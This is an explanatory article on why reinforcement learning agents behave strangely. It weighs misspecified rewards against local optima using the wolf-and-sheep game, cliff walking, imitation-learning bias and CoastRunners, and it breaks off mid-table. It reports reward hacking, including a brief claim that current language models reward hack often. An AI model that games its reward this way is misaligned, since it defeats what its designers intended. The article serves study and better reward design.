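# Local optima and badly specified environments as explanations for strange behaviour in reinforcement learning

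## The wolf that ran into a rock, and two ways to explain it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in a game or a simulated world and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens there. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. In the university lecture slides *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson describes the usual aim as learning to maximise expected reward, which is the reward the program collects on average.

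Programs trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learn strategies that look absurd. People usually offer one of two explanations. The designer may have written the reward or the rules of the simulated world badly, so that the absurd strategy really does score best. Or training may have got stuck on a strategy that scores better than any similar one, but far worse than a quite different one. It matters which explanation is right, because training longer on a faulty reward only makes the program follow the absurd strategy more reliably, and rewriting a sound reward can introduce a fault.

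### The game

In March 2021 a small wolf-and-sheep game went viral on the Chinese web. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI, covered it twice in his newsletter, ChinAI. *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality* gives it a few lines, and *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises a longer account from the Chinese outlet AI Era.

The designers wanted a wolf that ate as many sheep as possible. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock. It also lost 0.1 points for every second it took to catch a sheep, presumably to make it hurry.

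A member of the team who goes by Sdust said that after 20,000 training iterations, the wolves were getting worse and worse at catching sheep. The wolf had learned to run into a boulder instead. According to ChinAI, it lost fewer points by hitting the boulder than by chasing sheep and failing to catch them, because it lost as many points for ten seconds of running as for hitting the boulder.

In a video on the Chinese site Bilibili, Sdust said the main problem was too little training. When the team increased the number of iterations, the results began to improve, and the wolf eventually learned to catch the sheep.

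How plausible Sdust's diagnosis is depends on what an iteration was. ChinAI's summary, the source of the 20,000 figure, doesn't specify whether it was one step of the game, one whole game, or one adjustment of the program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a researcher who worked on robot learning at Google Brain, gives 100,000 to 10 million steps as the normal range for learning a standard simulated-robot task. One of the best Atari-playing programs of that time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human scores. If the wolf's 20,000 iterations were steps, its training had barely begun. If they were whole games, Sdust's diagnosis is less obvious, though still perfectly possible.

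### The vocabulary, with the wolf as the example

The *agent*, here the program that steers the wolf, chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The wolf's policy was a neural network, a large set of numbers that turned a description of the game into a movement. Training changed these numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction seemed to bring more reward, and the wolf came to run at rocks without anyone programming it to.

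An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end. Under the standard definition, which *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* repeats, an episode stops when it reaches either a terminal state or a preset length. A *termination* is a stop of the first kind, caused by an event in the game such as a crash or a catch. The preset length is a *time limit*, which ends the episode regardless of what the agent is doing. The wolf's rules as ChinAI lists them do not state that a crash ended the episode, although the newsletter describes the wolf as ending its life. A crash almost certainly did end the episode, because otherwise the wolf would have lost a point for hitting the rock and kept losing points as the seconds passed, so crashing would not have reduced its losses.

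The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. To use some invented timings, a wolf that catches a sheep after 20 seconds has a return of 10 − 2 = 8, if the episode ends there. A wolf that hits a rock after 3 seconds has −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, and one that runs about for 30 seconds, until a time limit stops it, and catches nothing has −3. Training pushes up the return, and the wolf catches more sheep only if that is how the return goes up. So training could have been working as usual even though the designers saw the wolf getting worse. A wolf that goes from −3 to −1.3 has improved by the only measure the training uses, even if it looks worse to a person counting sheep.

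Many training methods also apply *discounting*: they count a reward for less the later it comes. With rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ at successive steps and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, a ten-point sheep 20 seconds away counts for about 8.2 points at the start. ChinAI's list of rules includes no discount factor, and the three returns above are undiscounted.

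*Exploration* means trying actions that don't look best under the current policy, to find out what they lead to. The wolf could learn only from outcomes it had experienced. To learn that a sheep was worth ten points, it had to catch sheep often enough for training to connect the reward with the movements that came before it. Hitting a rock takes no skill, so an untrained wolf moving more or less at random will hit one early. The opposite of exploration is exploitation, which means repeating what already seems to work, and every training method has to balance the two. According to Irpan, an agent that explores too much gathers junk data and learns nothing, while one that exploits too much settles into habits that are far from the best.

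### Pac-Man and the room

A student team at Florida International University got a result much like the wolf's. In *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, Perez describes the team's four reward rules. Pac-Man gained reward for eating pellets and for eating ghosts, and lost reward when a ghost captured him and for living too long. The team added the last penalty because they wanted him to finish levels quickly. They planned to adjust the sizes of these rewards until he behaved as they wanted. In the first test, Pac-Man sat in place until a ghost came into view, then headed straight for it. The program that moved the ghosts could not handle this, and Pac-Man ended up chasing a ghost across the map.

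Perez attributes the behaviour to rewards that did not properly reflect what the team wanted. That explains the dash at the ghost well, because a large enough penalty for living makes it better to be caught early. It is a weaker explanation for sitting still. The penalty for living applies whether or not Pac-Man eats, so a Pac-Man that eats pellets while he waits for a ghost finishes with more reward than one that sits. As long as pellets are worth anything, no choice of sizes for the four rewards makes sitting the best behaviour, unless sitting somehow brought the ghost sooner. At least part of what the students saw was probably unfinished learning, which would hardly be surprising, since Perez was writing about a first training session.

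The other case comes from Irpan, who heard it from a coworker training an agent to navigate a room. An episode ended, with no penalty, if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were plentiful inside the room, and positive ones were too hard to get. The final policy walked out of bounds for a total reward of 0 instead of staying and risking a negative total. Irpan says that this story and the others he tells with it are second-hand and that he has seen no videos of the behaviour, but that none of it sounds implausible to him. The story is good evidence that practitioners recognise the pattern, though it only weakly supports any detail of the run.

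"Too hard to get" could mean that no policy could earn a positive return in that room, in which case walking out was the best possible behaviour and the design was at fault. It could also mean that a better policy existed but training had not found it. Irpan files the story under badly defined rewards, but the facts he gives fit either explanation.

The wolf, Pac-Man and the room agent were all in much the same situation. They lost reward by staying in the episode, the behaviour that earned reward was difficult, and they could easily end the episode.

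Many viewers thought the wolf had given up or chosen death. ChinAI reports Weibo posts whose writers recognised their own burnout in it. In one, the wolves are temporary workers, the sheep are unreachable promotions, bonuses and enviable marriages, and the rock is *tangping*, "lying flat", the decision of some young people to stop competing. The comparison was timely, since Zhu and Peng, in *From Diaosi to Sang to Tangping*, date the rise of the lying-flat movement to 2021 and trace its roots through a decade of online slang for young people's discontent. It works well as a remark about working life because the game did have a steady penalty, a distant reward and an easy way out. But it adds nothing to an explanation of the program based on the points alone. The policy turned a description of the game into a movement, and nothing in the rules required it to represent death, effort or a future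 it was turning down. In training, the crash was a −1 after which no more rewards arrived, and the result would have been the same if the designers had drawn the rock as a door marked "exit". Irpan and Perez both call their agents suicidal, which is harmless as shorthand but, taken literally, leads to the wrong prediction. One would not expect despair to lift because somebody ran the same game more times, yet on Sdust's account more runs brought the wolf back to the sheep.

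### Misspecification or a local optimum

The misspecification explanation is that the designer specified the reward or the environment wrongly. A *misspecified reward* is a reward function under which some unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended one. A *misspecified environment* is a task whose rules, end conditions, observations or simulator differ from what the designer meant. The wolf's environment would be misspecified if, for example, the designers had meant a rock to slow the wolf down but it ended the game instead. In either case the training has worked, and the agent's behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes this failure in a boat-racing game that gave points for items along the course. As Irpan retells it, collecting those items over and over scored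 higher than finishing the race.

On the local-optimum explanation, the reward may be sound. A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy scores higher. A wolf that hits a rock after 3 seconds can do slightly better by hitting it after 2. If it instead chases a sheep with no skill at chasing, it usually catches nothing and loses points for the extra seconds. Earning the ten points takes skill at chasing, which small changes to a wolf that runs at rocks do not produce.

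Ding's newsletter explains the wolf's behaviour as misspecification. The subtitle of the longer issue calls the wolf "A Misspecified AI System", and some of the Chinese viewers also questioned how the designers had set the rewards. Sdust, who built the game, blamed the length of training.

Sdust has the stronger argument about which behaviour the reward favoured. ChinAI mentions no change to the rules between the crashing wolf and the successful one, only more iterations. If that is all the team changed, the rewards of +10, −1 and −0.1 were the same for both wolves, and a reward function that truly ranked crashing above catching would not have produced a sheep-catching wolf with further training. But the team may have changed more than that. The source is a newsletter's summary of an article about a designer's recollection, with no scores or repeated runs, and people who are fixing a program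 often change several things at once. The story also slightly complicates the local-optimum explanation, because if more of the same training fixed the wolf's behaviour, the wolf was not permanently stuck. Either its exploration eventually carried it away from the rocks, or it had been on a *plateau*, a region where improvement is possible but so slow that training seems to have stopped.

Ding's label is still defensible in a looser sense. When he first mentioned the wolf, he had just recommended a paper on AI safety by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, which uses "specification" to mean defining a system's goal so that its behaviour matches what its operator intends. Rewards that produce a rock-seeking wolf after 20,000 iterations have not achieved that, even if more training later corrects the behaviour. The designers also chose to include the time penalty. Without it, a wolf that caught nothing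 would have lost no points by wandering, so it would have had no reason to crash into a rock. The rewards favoured crashing for a wolf that could not yet hunt, and the short training run ended before it had learned to. These explanations can both be true of the same run, and the disagreement over whether the wolf was "really" misspecified is partly about what the word means.

### Which is more common

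Irpan made the strongest claim about frequency, writing in 2018 that "reward hacking is the exception" and that the much more common case is a poor local optimum that comes from a bad balance between exploration and exploitation. By reward hacking, he meant a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind.

Irpan was speaking from experience and gave no counts. His direct examples are two failed runs, one in which a simulated two-legged runner learned to move along on its back, and one in which a simulated arm learned to spin at full speed instead of reaching for a target. He calls his explanation of the runner's behaviour a "best guess". He also tested a simple task, balancing a pendulum, with a reward he considered well shaped. He ran the same program ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a run. Seven runs worked and three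 did not. That is decent evidence that training often fails when nothing is wrong with the reward. It does not establish his full claim, because a failed run need not be stuck in a local optimum, and ten runs on a pendulum cannot show how often reward hacking happens elsewhere. Irpan also says that when a program does no better than chance, he cannot tell whether the cause is a bug, poor settings or bad luck.

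Collections of odd behaviour are no better as a guide to frequency. The wolf's fame led readers to a thread on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu with 28 examples of AI systems behaving unpredictably. People compile such lists because the cases are surprising, which favours clever exploits over failures like a robot arm that never learns to reach. Most runs of that duller kind are probably deleted. The cases are also hard to sort. Irpan counted the room-navigating agent as a reward problem, but knowing how much reward a skilled agent could have earned in that room might change the diagnosis to a local optimum. Any count would need that information for every case.

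Irpan's remark also concerned the agents of 2018, which mostly learned games and simulated robot tasks from scratch. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* reports nearly the opposite about current language models, that they reward hack frequently. Each is one writer's impression, and the two do not necessarily conflict. A language model already has a wide range of skills when its reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the early wolf, it is probably unable to do the task for less of its training, and it is probably better able to find loopholes in the reward.

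## Working out which behaviour the reward favours

A designer whose wolf runs at rocks can start by listing the behaviours the agent could settle into, including lazy and destructive ones, and calculating the return of each from the rules of the game. If the unwanted behaviour has the highest return, the problem is in the reward or the environment. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the designer has to find out why the agent did not learn it.

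### The wolf's returns

The wolf got 10 points for a catch, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 every second. The calculation also needs a time limit and the distance to the nearest rock, which ChinAI doesn't give. We assume that a rock is one second away, that a crash or a catch ends the episode, and that the episode otherwise ends after $T$ seconds. These assumptions and every value of $T$ below are invented, and only the three reward sizes come from the real game.

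A wolf that goes straight for the rock scores −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. A wolf that catches a sheep after $t$ seconds scores $10 - 0.1t$, which is more than −1.1 for any $t$ under 111, or almost two minutes. A wolf that neither catches a sheep nor crashes before the time limit of $T$ seconds scores $-0.1T$, which is worse than crashing if $T$ exceeds 11.

Most wolves in training fall somewhere between these cases and catch a sheep some of the time. Suppose that every chase lasts the full $T$ seconds and succeeds with probability $p$. The average return is then $10p - 0.1T$, and it equals the return of the crash when

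$$p = \frac{0.1T - 1.1}{10}.$$

| Assumed time limit | Return with no catch | Catch rate at which chasing and crashing score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | −2 | 9% |
| 30 seconds | −3 | 19% |
| 60 seconds | −6 | 49% |

A wolf that succeeds in 15% of its chases gets more reward from chasing than from crashing when the time limit is 20 seconds, but less when the limit is 30 seconds. The episode length, which a designer may have picked without much thought, therefore changes which behaviour the reward favours.

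The formula overstates the skill a wolf needs, because successful chases usually end before the time limit. If they take 20 seconds on average and failed ones last the full 60, the break-even rate falls from 49% to 35%.

It is also easy to leave a behaviour off the list. For example, a wolf could chase for ten seconds and then hit the rock if it has caught nothing. It scores 9 if it makes its catch at the tenth second and −2.1 if it doesn't, so this does better on average than crashing immediately if the wolf catches a sheep more than 9% of the time. That threshold is much lower than 49%, although the wolf also has less chance of a catch in only ten seconds. If a rock is always one second away, chasing for another second loses 0.1 points and a catch scores 11.1 points more than a crash, so the extra second raises the average score whenever the chance of a catch in that second is above about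 0.9%.

Under this reward, catching has the highest return of any policy in the game. But if a wolf cannot hunt, crashing has the highest return among the policies that it and its near variations can carry out.

On these assumptions, the wolf's reward is not misspecified in the strict sense. But if the sheep were so fast that even a perfect wolf caught a sheep in only 10% of its 30-second chases, crashing would be the best policy. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how often a good wolf can succeed, as well as the reward sizes. The later version of the wolf learned to catch sheep, which suggests that a good enough rate was possible.

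### The cliff grid and its two routes

The same calculation is easier for a small grid with a cliff, because everything about the grid is known. The example comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, and several software packages include a copy. In Gym's *Cliff Walking*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The cliff fills the ten squares between them. The agent moves one square at a time. pomdp's *Cliff_walking*, a version for the statistics language R, lists the same rewards as the book. Every step gives a reward of −1, except a step off the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends only at the goal, and there is no discounting.

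The shortest safe route goes up one square, eleven along the edge of the cliff and down one, taking 13 steps for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 steps and scores −17. An agent that falls on its first step and then takes the shortest route scores −113. Falling doesn't help any agent here, however unskilled, because it sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode.

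Sutton and Barto use the grid to compare two training methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which learn different routes from the same rewards. Both methods keep a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each square $s$ and move $a$. The number is an estimate of the return that follows if the agent makes that move from that square. After every step, the method shifts the estimate for the move just made towards a target. The target consists of the reward $r$ that the agent has just received plus an estimate of what will follow from the next square $s'$:

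$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning uses the estimate for the best move available in the next square, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the move $a'$ that the agent makes there. These estimates would be the same if the agent always made the move it rated best, but in the book's experiment each agent explores by picking a move at random one time in ten.

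The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and one random move in four points downwards, so each step along the cliff edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over the ten squares beside the cliff, the chance is about 22%. Q-learning's targets leave out this risk because they are calculated as if the agent always makes the best move next. Q-learning therefore learns the edge route, and its agent sometimes falls during training. Sarsa's targets include the risk, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning finds the better route but collects less reward per episode during training. If the random moves are gradually reduced to zero, both methods learn the edge route.

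The Sarsa agent's detour is the better route for an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time, though it may look like a local optimum. The edge route carries a 22% chance of losing 100 points, which lowers its average return by at least 22 points, while the top row takes only 4 extra steps. A designer who calculates returns by hand has to decide whether to count those random moves. It makes sense to do the calculation twice, once for the agent as it behaves in training and once with exploration switched off.

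### When a fall ends the episode

If a fall ended the episode instead of sending the agent back to the start, the grid would have two exits. Reaching the goal earns no reward and only stops the loss of a point per step. Falling would stop that loss too, so the exits would differ only in how many points the agent loses by taking each one.

If an agent loses 10 points for a fall, stepping off the cliff on its first move scores −10, while the best route to the goal scores −13. Jumping is therefore the best possible policy, and more training will only make the agent jump more reliably. The designer presumably meant the 10-point penalty as a deterrent, but it is too small because the agent loses more points by walking to the goal.

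If a fall loses 100 points and a time limit ends the episode after 200 steps, the jump scores −100, the best route still scores −13, and wandering until the limit scores −200. The situation is now the same as the wolf's, because the jump outscores only agents that take more than 100 steps, which in practice means agents that have not found the goal.

A video of the agent stepping off the cliff would look the same in both versions. We can distinguish them by comparing returns, because no policy beats the jump in the first version, while a 13-step policy does in the second. The second agent may still take a long time to find that policy, because early in training it will fall often and rarely reach the goal. An untrained agent moving at random has a one in four chance of stepping off the cliff on its first move, whereas reaching the goal takes at least 13 moves, nearly all in the right direction.

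### What discounting does to the comparison

All these returns are undiscounted. If the training applies a discount factor, the designer's calculation should use the same one. Discounting limits how much a steady penalty can ever cost. An agent that loses 1 point per step for ever has a discounted return of

$$-(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that wanders forever loses at most 10 points with $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, and at most 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows the same calculation for the version of the grid in which a fall ends the episode and the time limit is 200 steps.

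| Behaviour | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal | −13 | −12.2 | −7.5 |
| Wandering for 200 steps | −200 | −86.6 | −10 |
| Jumping at once, fall costs 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Jumping at once, fall costs 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward never favours a jump that loses 100 points, because the worst alternative loses only 10. At 0.99 it still doesn't favour the jump, though the margin is small. At 0.995, wandering can lose up to 200 points, and the jump is better under any time limit of 139 steps or more.

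In the last row of the table, the 10-point jump is the best policy on the grid without discounting or with a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9, walking to the goal is better because it loses only 7.5 points. Whether the reward is misspecified here therefore depends on the discount factor, which people usually think of as a setting of the training method, like the size of the updates.

With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a penalty of 0.1 per second adds up to at most 1 point. That is less than the 1.1 points the wolf loses by crashing, so even a wolf that hunts badly would not gain by it. At 0.99 per second, the penalty can add up to 10 points, and crashing beats an unsuccessful chase once the time limit reaches 12 seconds. So if the assumptions above are roughly right and the real wolf crashed because crashing earned more reward, its training used little or no discounting.

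Programs normally apply the discount once per decision, not once per second. If the wolf makes ten decisions a second, a factor of 0.99 per decision is about 0.90 per second. A designer who enters the familiar value of 0.99 may have chosen the stronger discount without realising it.

Heavy discounting is still a poor way to prevent crashing, because it shrinks the reward for catching a sheep as well as the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a ten-point sheep 30 seconds away is worth less than half a point at the start of the chase.

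### The sign of a steady reward

The wolf and the cliff are both cases of a general rule. When an agent can end an episode early, a steady negative reward favours ending it and a steady positive reward favours prolonging it. Ending the episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward at every later step, which is better than a run of penalties but worse than a run of bonuses.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Without discounting, an episode of $N$ steps that had return $G$ now has return $G + cN$. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence $N$, the ranking can change. For example, adding 0.2 points per second to the wolf's reward turns the time penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1. Crashing at once now scores −0.9 and wandering for 60 seconds scores 6, so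 the wolf has no reason to seek out a rock. But a catch after 5 seconds scores 10.5 and a catch after 50 seconds scores 15, so the best policy is now to follow the sheep and catch it just before the time limit.

The rule covers only the steady part of the reward, and a large reward at the end can outweigh it, as the ten points for a sheep do for a wolf with some skill. When nothing outweighs it, the steady part determines which behaviour the reward favours. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows the true probabilities of everything its environment might do. If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes that action, because the theory gives death the same value as a reward of zero for ever. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and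 the best when they are between −1 and 0. The agent's choice cannot be a failure of training, because it has nothing left to learn.

Real training runs show the same effect. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, shifted the rewards in standard simulated control tasks by a constant, so that they were all positive in one version and all negative in another. One task was to balance two linked rods on a moving cart, where the episode ends if the rods fall. He trained twelve agents with different seeds for 2,000 episodes in each version. With positive rewards, the agents reached an average score of 5,500.9 under one learning algorithm and 8,662.3 under another. With negative rewards, they reached 35.6 and 35.5. These low scores barely varied between seeds (standard deviations of 0.1 or less),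 so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Every agent trained with negative rewards had apparently learned to let the rods fall almost at once.

The experiment closely resembles the wolf's situation under laboratory conditions, and it isolates the effect of the reward's sign better than an anecdote could. The results were less consistent on a second task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The positive version did worse in one simulator and better in another, by much smaller margins. The rule fits best where failure happens quickly and ends the episode, as it does when a rod falls.

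Kobayashi blames a convention in the learning software. Most current methods learn to predict future reward, and they set the prediction to zero for everything after an episode ends. He argues that this overvalues failure whenever the ordinary rewards are negative. When he replaced the zero with a deliberately low estimate, the agents trained on negative rewards scored 6,019.9 and 8,132.1 on the balancing task. Evidently they could learn to balance from those rewards, and the zero had made falling attractive.

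But the zero is a mistake only in some tasks. If the game ends after a crash and no more points can follow, zero is the correct prediction, and an agent that crashes to save points is doing what the rules reward. If the designer stops the episode only to save computing time or protect a robot, the zero lets the agent escape all further penalties by failing, which the designer never intended. The wolf's designers may never have considered which case they intended.

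### Evidence from imitation learning

The largest body of evidence on the sign of rewards comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert performing the task. In one family of methods, a second program called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's. The agent's reward for a move depends on $D$, the probability that the discriminator assigns to the move being the expert's. Two common formulas for the reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. Both rise as the imitation improves, so a designer could easily regard the choice between them as a technical detail.

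*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a reward meant to produce imitation can favour a detour over the expert's own route. In its example task, the expert walks straight from a start to a middle point and then to a goal. With the positive formula and a fully trained discriminator, the step to the middle point earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal about 0.477, while a step backwards earns almost nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. An agent that reaches the middle, goes back to the start and then walks to the goal has a return of about 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice.

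Kostrikov and colleagues also ran a test without imitation. They fixed the discriminator at $D = 0.5$, so that the agent received the same positive reward for every move, and trained it to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score with no demonstrations and a reward that favoured only staying in the episode. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The agent learned these tasks once the discriminator also learned a reward for the state after the episode's end, which had previously been set to zero automatically.

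A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give rewards of either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that nearly all of them are negative early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy agent. Agents then commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert, much as the early wolf did.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two effects. *Survival bias* is the tendency of positive rewards to keep an agent in the episode, and *termination bias* is the tendency of negative rewards to make it end the episode. They calculated that if every step of an expert's route gives the same positive reward, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.62 does better by looping just short of the goal than by reaching it. At the usual 0.99, the loop is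 worth about fifty times as much as the final step.

Their experiments used five small grid worlds, some of which had wrong exits as well as the right one. With a constant positive reward, the agents completed none of the tasks. A constant negative reward gave more varied results:

| Task | How the episode can end | Success with a constant negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal in an empty room | At the goal only | 100% |
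| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | At the goal only | 25% |
| Open the red door out of four | At any door | 38% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | When the blue door opens | 0% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | At the goal or in the lava | 65% |

In the empty room, the goal is the only way out, so an agent that just minimises its losses does what the designer wants. In the task with red and blue doors, opening the red door first takes extra steps for no extra reward, so the best policy under the constant penalty goes straight to the blue door and fails. With four doors, the agent opens the nearest one. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25% for this task, which is what one would expect if one door in four is red, but its table gives 38%. The difference matters little for the argument, and none of these percentages is precise, since there were only three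 seeds with 20 test episodes each.

Such a calculation leaves out how hard the favoured behaviour is to find. In the key task, reaching the goal is again the only way to end the episode early, so the reward favours the right behaviour, as it does in the empty room. But the agents succeeded only a quarter of the time, presumably because fetching a key and unlocking a door is hard to discover when every step gives the same reward.

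Jena and colleagues conclude that negative rewards fail when a task has several exits, but their results show a milder effect. With a trained discriminator, the always-negative formula succeeded in 83% to 93% of test episodes on the three tasks with wrong exits, against 91% to 97% for the formula that allows both signs. A reward that carries information about the task can apparently overcome most of the tendency to take the nearest exit. The results with constant rewards are better evidence that this tendency exists.

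Later work treats this bias as a well-known problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation methods, includes a pair built to expose it. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit or leave through an exit. Every reward is +1 in one version, so staying is best, and −1 in the other, so leaving is best. A method with a built-in bias towards staying or leaving does well on one version and badly on the other. *LS-IQ* (2023), which presents another imitation method, also points out that using a fixed value of zero after the end of an episode can introduce either bias.

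The bias can also make a method look better than it is. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of training, an agent can solve two popular test tasks, CartPole and MountainCar, as long as its learned reward has the right sign. In CartPole the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any steady positive reward teaches balancing. The agent can learn to climb in MountainCar from any steady negative reward, because the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A high score on either task is little evidence that the method has learned anything from the expert. The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user tries to train the affected methods on episodes of varying length.

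On harder tasks, choosing the right sign for the reward is not enough. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that purely positive rewards worked for the one-legged Hopper but not for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Purely negative rewards worked for lifting an object with a robot arm, but not for fitting a nut onto a peg.

Designers also use the rule deliberately. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave the agents in their comparison runs −1 at every step, a steady penalty like the wolf's, because they wanted the robot arm to finish its task as fast as possible. Success triggered the end state, so the agent could not escape the penalty by failing. If dropping an object had also ended the episode, the same −1 would have given an arm that could not yet do the task a reason to drop the object.

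## Checking the reward function for errors

A calculation of returns, like the one for the wolf, only compares behaviours the designer has thought of. In the best-known cases of misspecified rewards, the agent found a behaviour the designers had not considered. Designers therefore also need ways to look for errors in the reward, preferably before training.

### The boat and the Lego block

CoastRunners is the boat-racing game that OpenAI wrote about in 2016. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring boat would also finish the race.

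The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat had knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The agent's 20% lead over human players would not alone prove that the reward was at fault, because the players may have been trying to win the race. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's statement that circling earned more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

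OpenAI borrowed this reward from a scoring system that the game's makers had designed for people, who presumably want to win regardless of the points. A designer could have found the loophole by looking for rewards that an agent can collect more than once. Because the targets reappear, an agent can keep scoring from them until the episode ends, and finishing the race would only stop the points. Kostrikov and colleagues' imitation example has the same fault, since a detour collected the same reward twice.

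Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. One part of the reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm tipped the block over so that this face pointed upwards. The face was then about one block's height above the table, roughly where it would be if the red block stood on the blue one. Tipping the block therefore produced about as much of this height reward as stacking it, and was far easier.

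A DeepMind post (2020) attributes such cases to a misspecified task rather than any flaw in the learning algorithm. That explanation fits the boat well, but the Lego block is less clear-cut. If another part of the reward gave a bonus for a finished stack, stacking still scored highest, and the tipped block was a local optimum created by a badly chosen intermediate reward.

### Eight checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, set out eight checks for a reward function. They applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and examined ten of these in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They treat failing any of checks 1 to 5 as a fault in the reward function, and failing any of checks 6 to 8 as a warning.

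1. Unsafe reward shaping. The designer separates rewards for outcomes, such as arriving, from rewards for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Rewards of the latter kind can change which policy is best, so they need a guarantee that they don't.
2. Preference orderings. The designer takes two runs of which people clearly prefer one, and checks that the preferred run has the higher return.
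3. Accepted risk. The designer works out how likely failure has to be before the reward favours not trying at all, and compares the answer with the risk that people would accept.
4. Learnable loopholes. If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, the designer calculates the return of one such run, then the return of the same run with the undesirable part edited out. If the edited run scores less, the reward probably has a loophole.
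5. Missing attributes. An outcome that the reward leaves out counts for nothing. A car that earns reward only for progress has no reason to spare its passengers hard acceleration.
6. Redundant attributes. Two parts of the reward may measure the same outcome and so count it twice, as a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs would.
7. Trial-and-error design. A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well may end up with a reward that suits only that learning algorithm and that length of training.
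8. Incomplete description. The designer writes down the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Gaps suggest that nobody has thought about them.

Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and examined eight of them in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One paper, about a racing game, reported that its cars did not take the best line round the track, partly because the reward favoured staying in the centre. In another paper, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

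The surveyors judged that all ten rewards they examined closely lacked at least one important attribute, though they call this judgement highly subjective. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the task. CoastRunners fails the check for missing attributes because its score did not include progress around the course.

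### When a crash outscores a parked car

To check preference orderings, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car.

Their calculation for CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how the check works. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, 2 for leaving the lane entirely and 2 for driving fully onto the pavement. Suppose that the route is 1 km long and that the car reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane halfway and is a total wreck. Its return is

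$$500 + (0.05 \times 60) - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501.$$

The parked car scores 0. The penalty for a crash equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre, so the only significant loss from crashing is the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the journey.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
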